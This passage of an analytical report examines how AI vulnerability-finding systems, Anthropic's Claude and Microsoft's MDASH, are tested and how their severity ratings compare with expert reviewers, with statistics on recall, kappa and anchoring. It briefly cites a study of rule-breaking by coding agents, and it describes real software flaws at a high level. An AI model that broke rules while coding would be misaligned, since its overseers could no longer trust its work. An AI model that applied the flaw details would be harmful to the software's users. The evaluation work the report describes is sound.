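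Reviewers can sample discarded findings only if the system records what it considered and dropped. If a model produces no candidate findings for a file, the only comparable check is for an expert to audit the file from scratch. Such an audit is slow, and experts miss flaws too, as wolfSSL's engineers did.

### Planting flaws and replaying old ones

Testing a system on known flaws requires no fresh audit, because the tester already knows which flaws the system should find. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports two kinds of test of MDASH, its system of cooperating AI agents for finding vulnerabilities. In the first, MDASH scanned a driver into which Microsoft had deliberately inserted 21 vulnerabilities. In the second, it scanned versions of two Windows components from before Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities that its security team had confirmed over five years. The last column gives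 the lowest recall reasonably consistent with each result, calculated the same way as the rule of three.

| Test | Flaws found | Recall | Lower limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with planted flaws | 21 of 21 | 100% | 87% |
| clfs.sys, a Windows logging component | 27 of 28 | 96% | 84% |
| tcpip.sys, a Windows networking component | 7 of 7 | 100% | 65% |

The limits allow only for chance, and they apply to flaws like the ones tested. Microsoft uses the driver to interview security researchers, so its flaws are presumably ones that a good candidate can find in a limited time. But Microsoft has never published the driver's code, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. MDASH also produced no false positives on the driver, which matters because a system that flagged every line would have perfect recall.

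Old vulnerabilities are more realistic than ones designed for a test, but a list of them includes only flaws that people have already found. Suppose a component contains 100 vulnerabilities, 40 of a kind that people tend to find and 60 that are subtler. If an AI system finds 96% of the first group and half of the second, testing it on known cases will give a recall of 96%, while its recall across all 100 is about 68%.

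A replay can also overstate the performance of a system whose developers learned from past cases. Microsoft based MDASH's agents on research into earlier vulnerabilities and their fixes, and it credits part of the clfs.sys result to an add-on its engineers wrote for that component. Microsoft cautions that the historical results do not predict how many future bugs MDASH will find.

Microsoft also cites MDASH's score of 88.45% on CyberGym, a public set of 1,507 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. Each task describes a vulnerability, and the system has to produce an input that triggers it, so the score doesn't measure recall in the same sense. Of the cases where MDASH looked in the wrong part of the code, 82% had vague descriptions that named no function or file. An ordinary search for unknown flaws starts with no description.

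A fairer replay would use vulnerabilities discovered only after the scan, since neither the model nor its developers could have learned from them. Testers would take a project that an AI system had already scanned, wait for further reports, and count how many of the confirmed vulnerabilities were in the code when it was scanned. This still leaves out flaws that nobody ever finds, and it takes months. curl is a rough example. The scan in May found one vulnerability, and the batch from OSS-Scanner in November contained five. If those five were all different from the first and already in the code in May, the first scan's recall was at most one in six.

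## When the severity rating is wrong

A model can find a real vulnerability but rate its severity wrongly. In Anthropic's programme, Claude's severity ratings largely determine which findings the outside firms review first, so a critical flaw that Claude rates low may wait years for review.

### How people rate severity

The usual method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a rater's answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. SingCERT's *Security Bulletin 15 April 2026* (2026), a weekly list from Singapore's cyber emergency team, gives the standard bands. A score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, and anything lower is low.

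CVSS version 3.1 has eight base metrics. Four measure how difficult the attack is: whether the attacker can work over a network (attack vector), whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control (attack complexity), what access the attacker needs beforehand (privileges required), and whether a victim has to do something such as open a file (user interaction). A fifth, scope, measures whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The last three rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high.

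Each answer has a numerical weight. If the damage stays within the component, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

$$\text{impact} = 6.42\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)]$$

$$\text{exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

A flaw might let someone read private files over a network without any help from a victim. The loss of confidentiality is high, which has a weight of 0.56, so the impact is 3.6. If the attacker needs no account, the exploitability is 3.9 and the score is 7.5, or high. If the attacker must already be an administrator, the exploitability drops to 1.2 and the score to 4.9, or medium, even though the faulty line of code could be identical.

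Severity is hard to judge from source code. The code may show that a function reads the wrong file, but the privileges an attacker needs can depend on how people install and configure the program. Whether an attacker can reach the function may depend on other software, as with wolfSSL's certificate flaw. The harm depends on what that file contains.

Two raters can agree on most metrics and still give a flaw different severity ratings. NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, compares its own analysts' answers with those of the organisations that issue CVE records. For one flaw, CVE-2025-23213, the two sides agreed on six of the eight metrics. One side rated the losses of confidentiality and integrity high, which gave a score of 8.7 (high). The other rated both low because neither loss appeared critical, which gave a score of 5.4 (medium).

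Many projects also have their own severity rules. Anthropic explains on its dashboard that Claude has no access to these rules when it rates a finding. The firms do take the rules into account, which Anthropic says is why their ratings tend to be lower.

It isn't clear how Claude rates severity. Anthropic's glossary defines severity only as the assessor's rating of impact. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, objected that the ledger includes no CVSS metrics, so Claude, the firms and the maintainers may all have used different methods. Two of the report titles on the dashboard quote a CVSS score, so someone uses CVSS at least occasionally. If Claude usually rates impact alone, its ratings will tend to be higher than CVSS scores, which also account for how difficult the attack is.

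### Claude's ratings and the firms'

The November dashboard compares the two sets of ratings for 1,868 findings. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total | Firm agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 | 56% |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 | 96% |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 | 91% |
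| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 | 79% |

Claude and the firms gave the same rating to 88.0% of these findings and were within one level on 97.9%. These figures are almost the same as those Anthropic published in April for 198 reports. Agreement is high largely because 60% of the findings are in the second row, where the firms nearly always agreed with Claude. A model that rated every finding high without reading any code would have matched the firms 65% of the time.

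Claude's critical ratings were much less reliable, since the firms agreed with only 56% of them. They lowered most of the others by one level, but 14 went all the way to low. Claude's main fault was using the critical label too often. It seldom missed a critical flaw in this group, and had given that label to 170 (90%) of the 189 findings that the firms judged critical.

Of the 225 disagreements, 169 were cases where Claude's rating was higher than the firm's, and 56 were cases where it was lower.

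The 56 understated ratings include some serious mistakes. Of the 438 findings Claude rated medium or low, the firms judged 38 (9%) to be critical or high. Five of the 38 were critical, and Claude had rated three of those low. That is surprisingly many, since Claude rated only 34 findings in the table low. Recording errors could explain some of the three-level jumps, but Anthropic hasn't published enough detail to check.

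### Why the May and November figures disagree

In May, 69% of the confirmed findings that Claude had rated critical or high kept one of those ratings after review. In the November table, 96% (1,373 out of 1,430) did. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that Claude's ratings became much more accurate in less than six months.

Part of the difference comes from which findings are in the table. It covers only findings that the firms reviewed and that are on Anthropic's ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report, so it leaves out most confirmed findings. On the May dashboard, Anthropic said it reported critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, and by November it described these as its priority. A finding that a firm downgrades to medium is therefore less likely to appear in the table, which is a form of verification bias.

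By May, reviewers had lowered 493 real findings from critical or high to medium or low. The November table contains only 57 such findings, so at least 436 are missing unless the firms later raised their ratings again. A better model wouldn't explain their absence, because adding accurately rated findings to the table doesn't remove older ones.

Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. If 69% of these ratings still held among all confirmed findings, a finding whose critical or high rating held would have to be about 11 times as likely to reach the table as one the firms downgraded.

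Of the 457 findings in the table that the firms rated medium or low, Claude had rated only 57 critical or high. In May, reviewers had downgraded 493 findings and confirmed only about 139 that Claude had originally rated medium or low. If Anthropic chose what to report purely by the firms' ratings, downgraded findings should make up more of the 457. The firms have reviewed more medium-rated findings since May, which explains some of this, but downgrades may also have become less common.

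Newer models could be one reason. The November figures are not limited to Mythos Preview, and other Claude models may rate severity better. Anthropic doesn't break the table down by model, so nobody outside the company can test this.

A different balance between critical and high ratings can't explain the difference. In the November table, 93% of the findings Claude rated critical and 97% of those it rated high stayed in one of those two bands, so no mixture of the two groups would give a figure near 69%. A shift towards projects or types of bug that are easier to rate could still have contributed, but there is no public breakdown of the ratings by project or type.

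The 69% is therefore the better guide to how often a critical or high rating survives review, because it covers every such finding that reviewers had confirmed by May, whereas the 96% covers findings that Anthropic chose to report. Even the 56% for critical ratings is probably too favourable to Claude, because critical findings that the firms lowered to medium or low are also likely to be missing from it.

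### Maintainers' ratings

Maintainers judge Claude's severity ratings even more harshly. In September, Garrity compared ratings for ledger findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Even if Claude's group included every finding that maintainers rated critical or high, maintainers would have kept at most 56% of it in those bands. Garrity suspects that Claude was making a generic judgement instead of following a severity specialist's instructions.

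Echo's analysis, which Help Net Security reported, covers only the 27 findings with CVE records among the advisories published by May. It compares Claude's ratings with independent CVSS scores and the maintainers' assessments.

| | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 8 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Maintainers and independent scores | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

The ratings differed for 14 of the 27 findings. Claude's rating was too high for 13 of them and too low for one, a flaw in the data-processing tool jq. Only one of its eight critical ratings held. Eight is a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the contrast with the firms. If 56% of critical ratings normally held, one or none out of eight would hold only about 1.5% of the time.

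These two comparisons cover different findings from the November table, so stricter maintainers may not be the only reason for the gap. Maintainers' ratings usually come from published advisories, which leave out most flaws not yet patched.

The new deadlines in Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which take effect soon, are shorter for critical and high-severity flaws, so an exaggerated rating could leave a busy maintainer with 15 fewer days. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity, but it may make an exception for reasons such as credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. Deferring is sensible because maintainers know their software best, but it also gives an overloaded maintainer a reason to prefer a medium rating.

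### Temporal and MinIO

Two of the downgrades show what a rater can miss by looking only at the code.

Temporal is a server that runs workflows, which are long jobs with many steps, such as processing an order. Different teams or customers who share a cluster of these servers each keep their workflows in a separate namespace. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), the public record of the finding, describes a way to manipulate or delete workflows in somebody else's namespace. The server checked the namespace ID in a request but then acted on the namespace name, which the attacker could set to anything. A trusted internal component would then carry out the attacker's command with its own privileges.

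Claude found the flaw by reading the code and rated it critical. The report included no working demonstration, and no outside firm had rated the finding.

Temporal's CVE record, *Cross Namespace Access via Batch Operation* (2026), gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 2.3, which is low. An attacker needs permission to write to a namespace on the same cluster and must know or guess the victim's workflow IDs. The server must also be configured to give its internal components authority across namespaces. Temporal judged that any damage to integrity and availability would be low and expected no loss of confidentiality.

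The low rating may not be right for everyone. The flaw also affected Temporal Cloud, the company's hosted service, when the attacker and the victim were on the same part of it. The attacker there could be another customer, whereas on a private cluster it might be a colleague. A workflow ID based on an order number may also be easy to guess.

Tenable's *CVE-2026-5199* (2026), a security company's page on the same flaw, lists a score of 7.1 (high) under CVSS 3.1 next to the 2.3 under version 4.0. The newer version has an extra metric for conditions that must already hold on the target, and it calculates scores differently. But much of the gap comes from the raters' judgements, since the 3.1 score is based on a high loss of integrity. With Temporal's answers about damage, the 3.1 formula would give 4.9, or medium. The same flaw can be low, medium or high, depending on the version of CVSS and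 one or two judgements about damage. None of these scores is critical, so Claude's rating still looks too high.

MinIO is a storage system that can spread files across several servers. NVD's *CVE-2026-42600 Detail* describes a flaw in the channel these servers use to communicate, which lets a caller read files outside the storage drives. The caller must already hold the cluster's root token, its most powerful credential. An attacker with that token can presumably already read everything in the store, so the flaw adds access only to other files on the server.

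How useful those other files are to an attacker depends on how MinIO is installed. GitLab's copy of the advisory warns that an attacker can read password files and access tokens anywhere on the host machine if MinIO runs in a container with full administrator rights, which was long the default for its official image. These stolen secrets stay useful even after the owner changes the cluster's credentials.

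Claude rated this flaw critical, the outside firm rated it high, and MinIO rated it medium, according to a copy of Anthropic's record in the vulnerability database Vulners. The advisory's CVSS 4.0 score is 6.9, a tenth of a point below high, so the firm and MinIO may have disagreed less than their labels suggest. Anthropic published the report but withdrew it in August. The page that replaced it, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026), gives no reason for the withdrawal and omits the original text, so outsiders can't use it to check how Claude justified its rating.

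### What each kind of mistake costs

When reviewers check the findings rated most severe first, a finding rated too high takes up time that could have gone to a more important one, and a finding rated too low may never be checked.

In this invented example, a queue contains 100 real findings, 20 of them serious, and reviewers have time for 30. They review the findings that Claude rated serious first, then the rest, in random order within each group. Each review costs $500, and each unreviewed serious flaw causes an average of $50,000 in damage. The last column adds the cost of reviewing overstated findings to the damage from unreviewed serious flaws.

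| Claude's mistakes | Findings rated serious | Serious flaws reviewed | Serious flaws missed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 0 | $0 |
| 10 overstated | 30 | 20 | 0 | $5,000 |
| 2 understated | 18 | 18.3 | 1.7 | $85,000 |
| 30 overstated | 50 | 12 | 8 | $409,000 |

Ten overstated findings waste ten reviews but do no other harm, because the reviewers still have time for every serious flaw. Two understated findings do about 17 times as much harm as those ten. But overstatement becomes the more harmful mistake when it leaves reviewers with more findings rated serious than they can check. With 30 overstated findings, they miss eight serious flaws that Claude had rated correctly.

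Extra reviewers would solve the last problem much more easily than the problem of understated ratings. With 50 reviews instead of 30, they would check all 50 findings rated serious and find all 20 serious flaws. If the ratings were understated, they would still miss an average of 1.2 serious flaws after 50 reviews, because the two that Claude underrated could be anywhere among the other 82 findings. Even after 90 reviews, they would have a 23% chance of missing at least one.

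In Anthropic's May figures, 38% of the reviews of findings rated critical or high went to findings that turned out to be false or less serious than rated. Thousands more findings with those ratings were still waiting for review, so each review of a false or overrated finding delayed another that might have been serious.

The number of understated flaws in the queue is much harder to estimate. In May, about 16,700 findings that Claude had rated medium or low had not been reviewed. If critical flaws were as common among them as in the November table, where the firms judged 5 of 438 to be critical, there would be about 190. That is probably too many, because the selection that keeps downgraded findings out of the table would also make upgraded findings more likely to appear in it. If critical and high findings were 11 times as likely as the rest to appear in this part of the table too, the number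 would be nearer 20.

Reviewing 500 of these findings at random would take about 19 days at the firms' recent pace and would help distinguish the two estimates. Reviewers would expect to find about six critical flaws if there were 190 in the queue, and probably none or one if there were 20.

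## When experts disagree with one another

Estimates of how often Claude misjudges severity treat the outside firms' ratings as correct, but another expert might have rated the same finding differently. According to Anthropic's May update, one of the six firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, assessed each finding. The update mentions no second rating, and Anthropic has published no figures on how often two firms agree.

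### Noise, information and standards

Some disagreement is noise, as when a reviewer misreads a line, gets tired, or answers the same borderline question differently on different days.

Reviewers may also have different information. Claude rated the MinIO flaw critical but MinIO rated it medium, probably because MinIO knows more about how people run its software.

Experts may also disagree because they apply different standards. An outside firm can count a bug as a confirmed vulnerability when curl's team, looking at the same facts, would call it an ordinary bug.

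A second opinion is most useful for catching random errors, because two people working separately seldom make the same mistake. It helps with missing information only if the second reviewer has that information, and asking the maintainer one question may help more than having three more people read the same code. A second opinion can't settle a difference in standards. Polling more experts shows how popular each standard is, but somebody still has to choose one, as Anthropic did with its policy of generally deferring to maintainers on severity.

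Two reviewers who disagree can often find the cause by comparing notes. If one of them spots a slip, the cause was noise. If one learns a new fact and changes the rating, the cause was missing information. If they understand each other fully and still disagree, they have different standards.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) gives an extreme example of different standards. It compared CVSS with several other scoring systems, including EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw. After the researchers sorted the scores into levels, CVSS and EPSS agreed no better than chance. More careful scoring wouldn't make them agree, because the two systems measure different things.

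### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of findings on which two reviewers give the same answer. It can mislead when one answer is very common. Two reviewers who each confirmed 94% of findings at random would agree 89% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²).

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, discounts this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

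Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is equal to chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

Claude and the firms gave the same severity rating to 88.0% of the 1,868 findings in the November table, so $p_o$ is 0.880. To get $p_e$, multiply the share of findings that Claude put in each category by the share that the firms put there, and add up the results. For "high", the shares are 60.4% and 65.4%, and the product is 0.395. The other three categories add only 0.063 between them, for a total of 0.458. Then

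$$\kappa = \frac{0.880 - 0.458}{1 - 0.458} \approx 0.78$$

Claude and the firms achieved about 78% of the agreement possible beyond chance, which is a kappa of about 0.78, with a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.03. A model that rated every finding high would have a kappa of zero, even though it would match the firms on 65% of these findings.

Ordinary kappa treats a critical finding rated high as just as bad a mismatch as a critical finding rated low. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, penalises larger gaps more:

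$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

In this formula, $o_{ij}$ is the number of findings that Claude rated $i$ and the firm rated $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. For ratings that are one, two and three levels apart, linear weights give penalties of 1, 2 and 3, and quadratic weights give 1, 4 and 9.

Weighted kappa for the severity table is 0.77 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic ones. The quadratic figure is lower because Claude and the firm were three levels apart on 17 findings, which make up less than 1% of the table but 36% of the quadratic penalty. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on only 60% of the controls but were more than one level apart on just one, and their quadratic kappa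 was also 0.73.

People often call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that such labels are unreliable when one category dominates, which is normal in security work. Suppose two reviewers agree on 94 of 100 findings. If each confirms half the findings, kappa is 0.88. If each confirms 94, kappa is only 0.47, because most of the agreement could have happened by chance. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports kappas slightly below zero between an AI judge and human annotators on rare kinds of rule-breaking by coding agents, despite high raw agreement. Anyone who publishes a kappa should therefore include the full agreement table, as Anthropic did with its severity ratings.

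Kappa also can't show who is right. Swapping Claude's ratings with the firms' would leave it unchanged, and two raters who always made the same mistakes would have a kappa of 1. The 0.78 applies only to the findings in the table, which leaves out most of those the firms downgraded.

### People scoring the same vulnerabilities

Knowing how well experts agree with one another would help in judging whether 0.78 is good. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant scored four flaws from a set of eight. Two of the eight were missing safeguards rather than vulnerabilities in the usual sense.

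The most disputed metric was scope, which records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. One participant said, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." On each of the five vulnerabilities for which the researchers examined scope, participants split about 60% to 40% between the two answers.

Other disputes were about what the words mean. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code on a web page, and it runs in the browser of anyone who visits. In the official CVSS examples, visiting the page counts as user interaction, and 58% of participants agreed. This is a difference in standards, and reading the documentation would presumably settle some of it, but about 30% of participants had never read it. Those who consulted it while scoring did better, whereas years of experience made no difference.

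Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed their severity rating for at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, with 27 going up and 24 going down. Because the changes split almost evenly, much of this looks like noise rather than participants generally becoming stricter or more lenient.

Wunder and colleagues' results may exaggerate how inconsistent Anthropic's reviewers are. The study deliberately used metrics that experts find difficult, and its participants worked from short descriptions. The participants typically spend about five minutes on a CVSS assessment, whereas the firms that review for Anthropic reproduce each flaw before rating it.

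Training may also help raters agree. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people scored threats to a payment system for AI agents. After two practice examples, they answered the questions in a detailed rubric, and the researchers calculated severity bands from their answers. Pairs of raters landed in the same band 92.3% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, and the study had no untrained group for comparison, so the result only suggests that training helps.

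In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) compared 44,180 CVE records that had CVSS ratings from both NVD and another organisation. In their main analysis, the two sources gave different scores to about 61% of the records. They disagreed most on attack complexity, user interaction and impact.

Even a single organisation can look inconsistent. Of 159 groups of Microsoft records with identical descriptions, weakness types and products, 75 contained different ratings. But Microsoft's descriptions may come from templates, so its raters could have known about differences that the text omits. Zhang and colleagues also asked NVD and other organisations why they disagree, and learned that some differences are correct. For example, a company that distributes Linux with extra protections switched on may rightly rate a flaw lower than the original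 developers.

### Seeing the model's rating first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a judgement one has already seen. A reviewer who knows that Claude rated a finding high may look for reasons to support that rating, and choose it in a borderline case. This increases agreement without making the ratings more accurate.

Anthropic has not published whether the firms see Claude's severity rating before giving their own. According to Anthropic's glossary, Claude rates each finding before any external review and the firm rates it during triage, so Claude's rating could have influenced the firm's but not the other way around. The May update describes the reviewers as re-assessing severity, which suggests that they know the original rating. Even if they aren't told, they could often guess it, since the findings rated most severe come first. Some report titles on Anthropic's dashboard also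 contain the word "critical", though it isn't clear whether Claude or a firm wrote them.

Seeing Claude's ratings could greatly increase reviewers' agreement with them without anyone noticing. Suppose reviewers who rated blind would agree with Claude 70% of the time. If they saw its ratings, accepted 60% of them automatically and judged the rest independently, they would agree 88% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7), which is the published figure. The firms made many rejections and downgrades, so they weren't approving everything automatically, but they may still have favoured Claude's rating in close cases.

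Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of the two sides disagreeing were about eight times as high when the other organisation published its score first as when NVD did. This looks like anchoring, as organisations may tend to follow NVD. Another possible explanation is that NVD may not add its own score when it accepts an existing one. The records that NVD scored after another organisation would then contain an unusually large share of disagreements, which would be another case of verification bias.

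Hiding the rating might not be enough, because the description of a flaw can also suggest how severe it is. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave an AI model a report showing that someone could change an account's email address without a password. The model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the report never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. It scored the same flaw 4.2 when given a version that separated the reporter's claims from the observed effects. This was one case from a small exploratory test, and people may be harder to mislead than the model.

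Anthropic could measure anchoring directly. It would draw 300 findings at random and send each to three firms, two of which would rate it blind while the third saw Claude's rating. Chance would decide which firm got which role. This design would answer two questions:

- **Does seeing the rating matter?** If reviewers who saw Claude's rating agreed with it 88% of the time and blind reviewers agreed 80% of the time, this sample would be large enough to show that the gap was not just chance.
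- **How well do experts agree with one another?** If two blind reviewers agreed with each other no more often than either did with Claude, its ratings would be about as consistent with the experts' as theirs are with one another's.

The 900 reviews would take about a month at the firms' recent pace. We would learn little from a much smaller trial, because its estimate of agreement would be too imprecise. For example, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of security risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. It had only 17 risks to compare, so its weighted kappa of 0.20 had a wide 90% interval, from −0.16 to 0.57.

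Another option is for each reviewer to record a rating, then see Claude's and revise their own if they wish. This needs no extra reviews and gives a blind rating for every finding, but it would probably understate anchoring, because people don't like to change an answer they have just written down.

### Combining several verdicts

When more than one reviewer judges a finding, someone has to decide how to combine their verdicts. Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSECURER*, had three reviewers independently judge each of two sets of AI findings. The findings described security flaws in "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do.

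| Reviewers who confirmed the finding | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 50 | 68 |
| Two | 24 | 16 |
| One | 11 | 13 |
| None | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 87 | 100 |

The researchers counted a finding as real if a majority of its three reviewers confirmed it, and 85% of the first set met that standard. The share would have been 57% if they had required all three votes and 98% if they had required only one. Agreement beyond chance, measured by a version of kappa for three or more raters, was about 0.16 for the first set and 0.31 for the second. Reviewers can therefore disagree a great deal even when a majority confirms 85% of findings, and a programme that collects one verdict per finding cannot detect that disagreement.

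A majority vote reduces noise if reviewers make mistakes independently. Three reviewers who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority 97.2% of the time.

**Adjudication** starts with two reviewers and calls in a third only when they disagree. With the same reviewers, each right 90% of the time, it is also right 97.2% of the time, but it needs an average of 2.18 reviews per finding instead of three. The third reviewer can ask the first two for their evidence, which helps when missing information caused the disagreement. But nobody looks again at a finding that the first two both got wrong.

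**The Dawid–Skene model**, published in 1979, estimates each reviewer's error rates without an answer key and gives more weight to reviewers who seem more reliable. It starts by treating the majority verdicts as correct and estimates the error rates from them. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each finding is real, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

A simplified version shows how agreement alone can reveal accuracy. Suppose reviewers A, B and C make independent mistakes, are each right more than half the time, and are equally accurate on real and false findings. If $p_A$ is A's accuracy and $a_{AB}$ is the share of findings on which A and B agree, then

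$$(2p_A-1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{AB}-1)(2a_{AC}-1)}{2a_{BC}-1}$$

In the first column of the next table, this is 0.54 × 0.36 / 0.24 = 0.81, so A is right 95% of the time. Swapping the letters in the formula gives the accuracy of B and C.

| | Independent mistakes | B and C share every mistake |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of A, B and C | 95%, 80%, 70% | 95%, 70%, 70% |
| A and B agree | 77% | 68% |
| A and C agree | 68% | 68% |
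| B and C agree | 62% | 100% |
| Estimated accuracy of A, B and C | 95%, 80%, 70% | 68%, 100%, 100% |

When the experts' mistakes are independent, the estimates are exactly right and useful. A majority vote of these three would be correct 92% of the time, less often than A alone. If half of the findings are real, the model would give A's answer even when B and C both disagree with it.

In the last column, B and C always give the same verdict, perhaps because they learned from the same faulty guide. Because the method counts their agreement as proof of accuracy, it estimates their accuracy at 100% and that of A, by far the best of the three, at only 68%. Majority vote also fails, since B and C outvote A whenever A disagrees with them.

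Reviewers are quite likely to make the same mistakes in triage. If they all read the same AI-written report, a persuasive error in it could mislead them all. The firms may also all tend to count bugs that maintainers would dismiss, and the model would then treat a strict reviewer's different standard as error. Planting findings with known answers among the rest would expose both problems.

### When the developer pays the reviewers

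Anthropic hires the firms that check its models' findings, and the share they confirm is a headline figure for a product it sells. A firm that wants its contract renewed has some reason to rate findings generously. This can influence even honest reviewers, because many ratings are judgement calls.

Firms also have an incentive to reject findings, because a maintainer may complain if they confirm a false one, but they will probably never hear about a real one they rejected. And the firms have lowered so many of Claude's ratings that they don't seem to be simply trying to please Anthropic.

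The payment terms could matter more than who pays. Feng and colleagues note that researchers who report flaws for rewards usually earn more for severe ones, and that their reports tend to focus on what a flaw could lead to. Paying a firm for each confirmed finding would give it a similar reason to exaggerate, while paying it for each review would not. In its public descriptions of the programme, Anthropic doesn't say which arrangement it uses.

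If each firm handles different projects, comparing their confirmation rates would show little about how strict they are, because a firm that receives better findings would look more lenient. Assigning findings to firms at random would fix this without any extra reviews. If each firm reviewed about 1,000 findings, its confirmation rate would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is narrow enough to identify an unusually lenient firm.

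The programme would learn more if the firms' assignments overlapped. Six firms make 15 pairs. If both firms in each pair separately reviewed a set of 20 findings, with a different set for each pair, the programme would need 300 extra reviews, or about 11 days of the firms' time, and each firm would share 100 findings with the others. Suppose one firm disagreed with the others about the severity of 20 of its 100. If it gave the higher rating in about half of those 20 cases, the likely cause would be noise, but if it did so in 15 or more, it would probably be using a different standard. If an outside body such as OpenSSF chose and paid for the second reviewer, the programme could also test whether the firms that Anthropic pays are more generous than one it doesn't.

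## Using AI to check AI findings

An AI model could give a second opinion on every finding in Anthropic's queue, including the 31,590 that no outside firm has reviewed. Anthropic and Microsoft already use AI checks to decide which findings people see. AI verdicts can also help estimate how many findings are real if people check some of those verdicts.

### Anthropic's final check

Carlini and colleagues describe how Mythos Preview produced its first findings. The model scores each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5. Copies of the model then start on the highest-scoring files. Each copy works in a sealed-off environment with the program and its source code but no internet access. It reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and runs the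 program to test the guess. It then reports either that it found nothing or a bug with a proof of concept.

As a last step, the researchers give the bug report to a fresh copy of Mythos Preview and ask, "Can you please confirm if it's real and interesting?" They include "interesting" because the check is meant to remove bugs that are technically valid but affect perhaps one user in a million.

That prompt may work well for a filter, but its answers would be hard to use as measurements, because a rejected report could be false, or true but unimportant. Asking the model to "confirm" a report may also nudge it towards agreeing. And because the checker is the same model as the finder, it may be misled by the same things.

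Results from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's opt-in service, give some idea of how good AI findings are before any firm reviews them. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that penetration testers assessed 97 critical- or high-rated findings from an early version, across 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. If the 97 were a random sample of such findings, the invalid share is probably below 5%.

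curl's batch from the same service did much worse, with only five vulnerabilities among 45 findings, but those were lower-rated and curl's own team judged them. The testers would have known less about what each of the 48 projects counts as a vulnerability.

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic might eventually have to relax its human review, and promised to say so publicly if it did. OSS-Scanner relaxes it for projects that enrol. Pogorelec explains that maintainers of these projects can tell Anthropic which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity. This should help with the mistakes curl saw, because a model can't reliably work out a project's threat model from its code.

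### How MDASH checks its findings

Checking is a larger part of MDASH, Microsoft's system of more than 100 AI agents. Microsoft divides the work into five stages:

1. Prepare: the system indexes the code and studies past changes to work out where an attacker could get in.
2. Scan: "auditor" agents read the code and propose candidates, with their evidence.
3. Validate: "debater" agents argue for and against each candidate, mainly about whether an attacker could reach the flaw and exploit it.
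4. Dedupe: the system merges candidates that describe the same flaw, for instance because one patch would fix them all.
5. Prove: where the type of bug allows it, agents build an input that should trigger the flaw and run it, using a tool such as AddressSanitizer to catch memory errors.

One flaw MDASH found was in the Windows service that negotiates encrypted VPN connections. When the service reassembled a fragmented message, it copied a record containing the address of a block of memory. It then released that block twice, once for the original record and once for the copy, which corrupts memory. On a machine set up to accept such connections, an attacker could use this flaw to run code without logging in.

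The mistake involved six files, so it was hard to see in any one of them. The strongest evidence was that the programmers had handled the copy correctly elsewhere in the same code. An auditor has to notice that contrast, and the debaters then test whether it matters.

The prove stage suits this flaw well because two packets trigger it, with no special timing. It is less suited to another flaw that MDASH found in Windows networking. An attacker can exploit that flaw only if parts of the system act in a particular order within a very short time, so a test could easily fail to trigger it.

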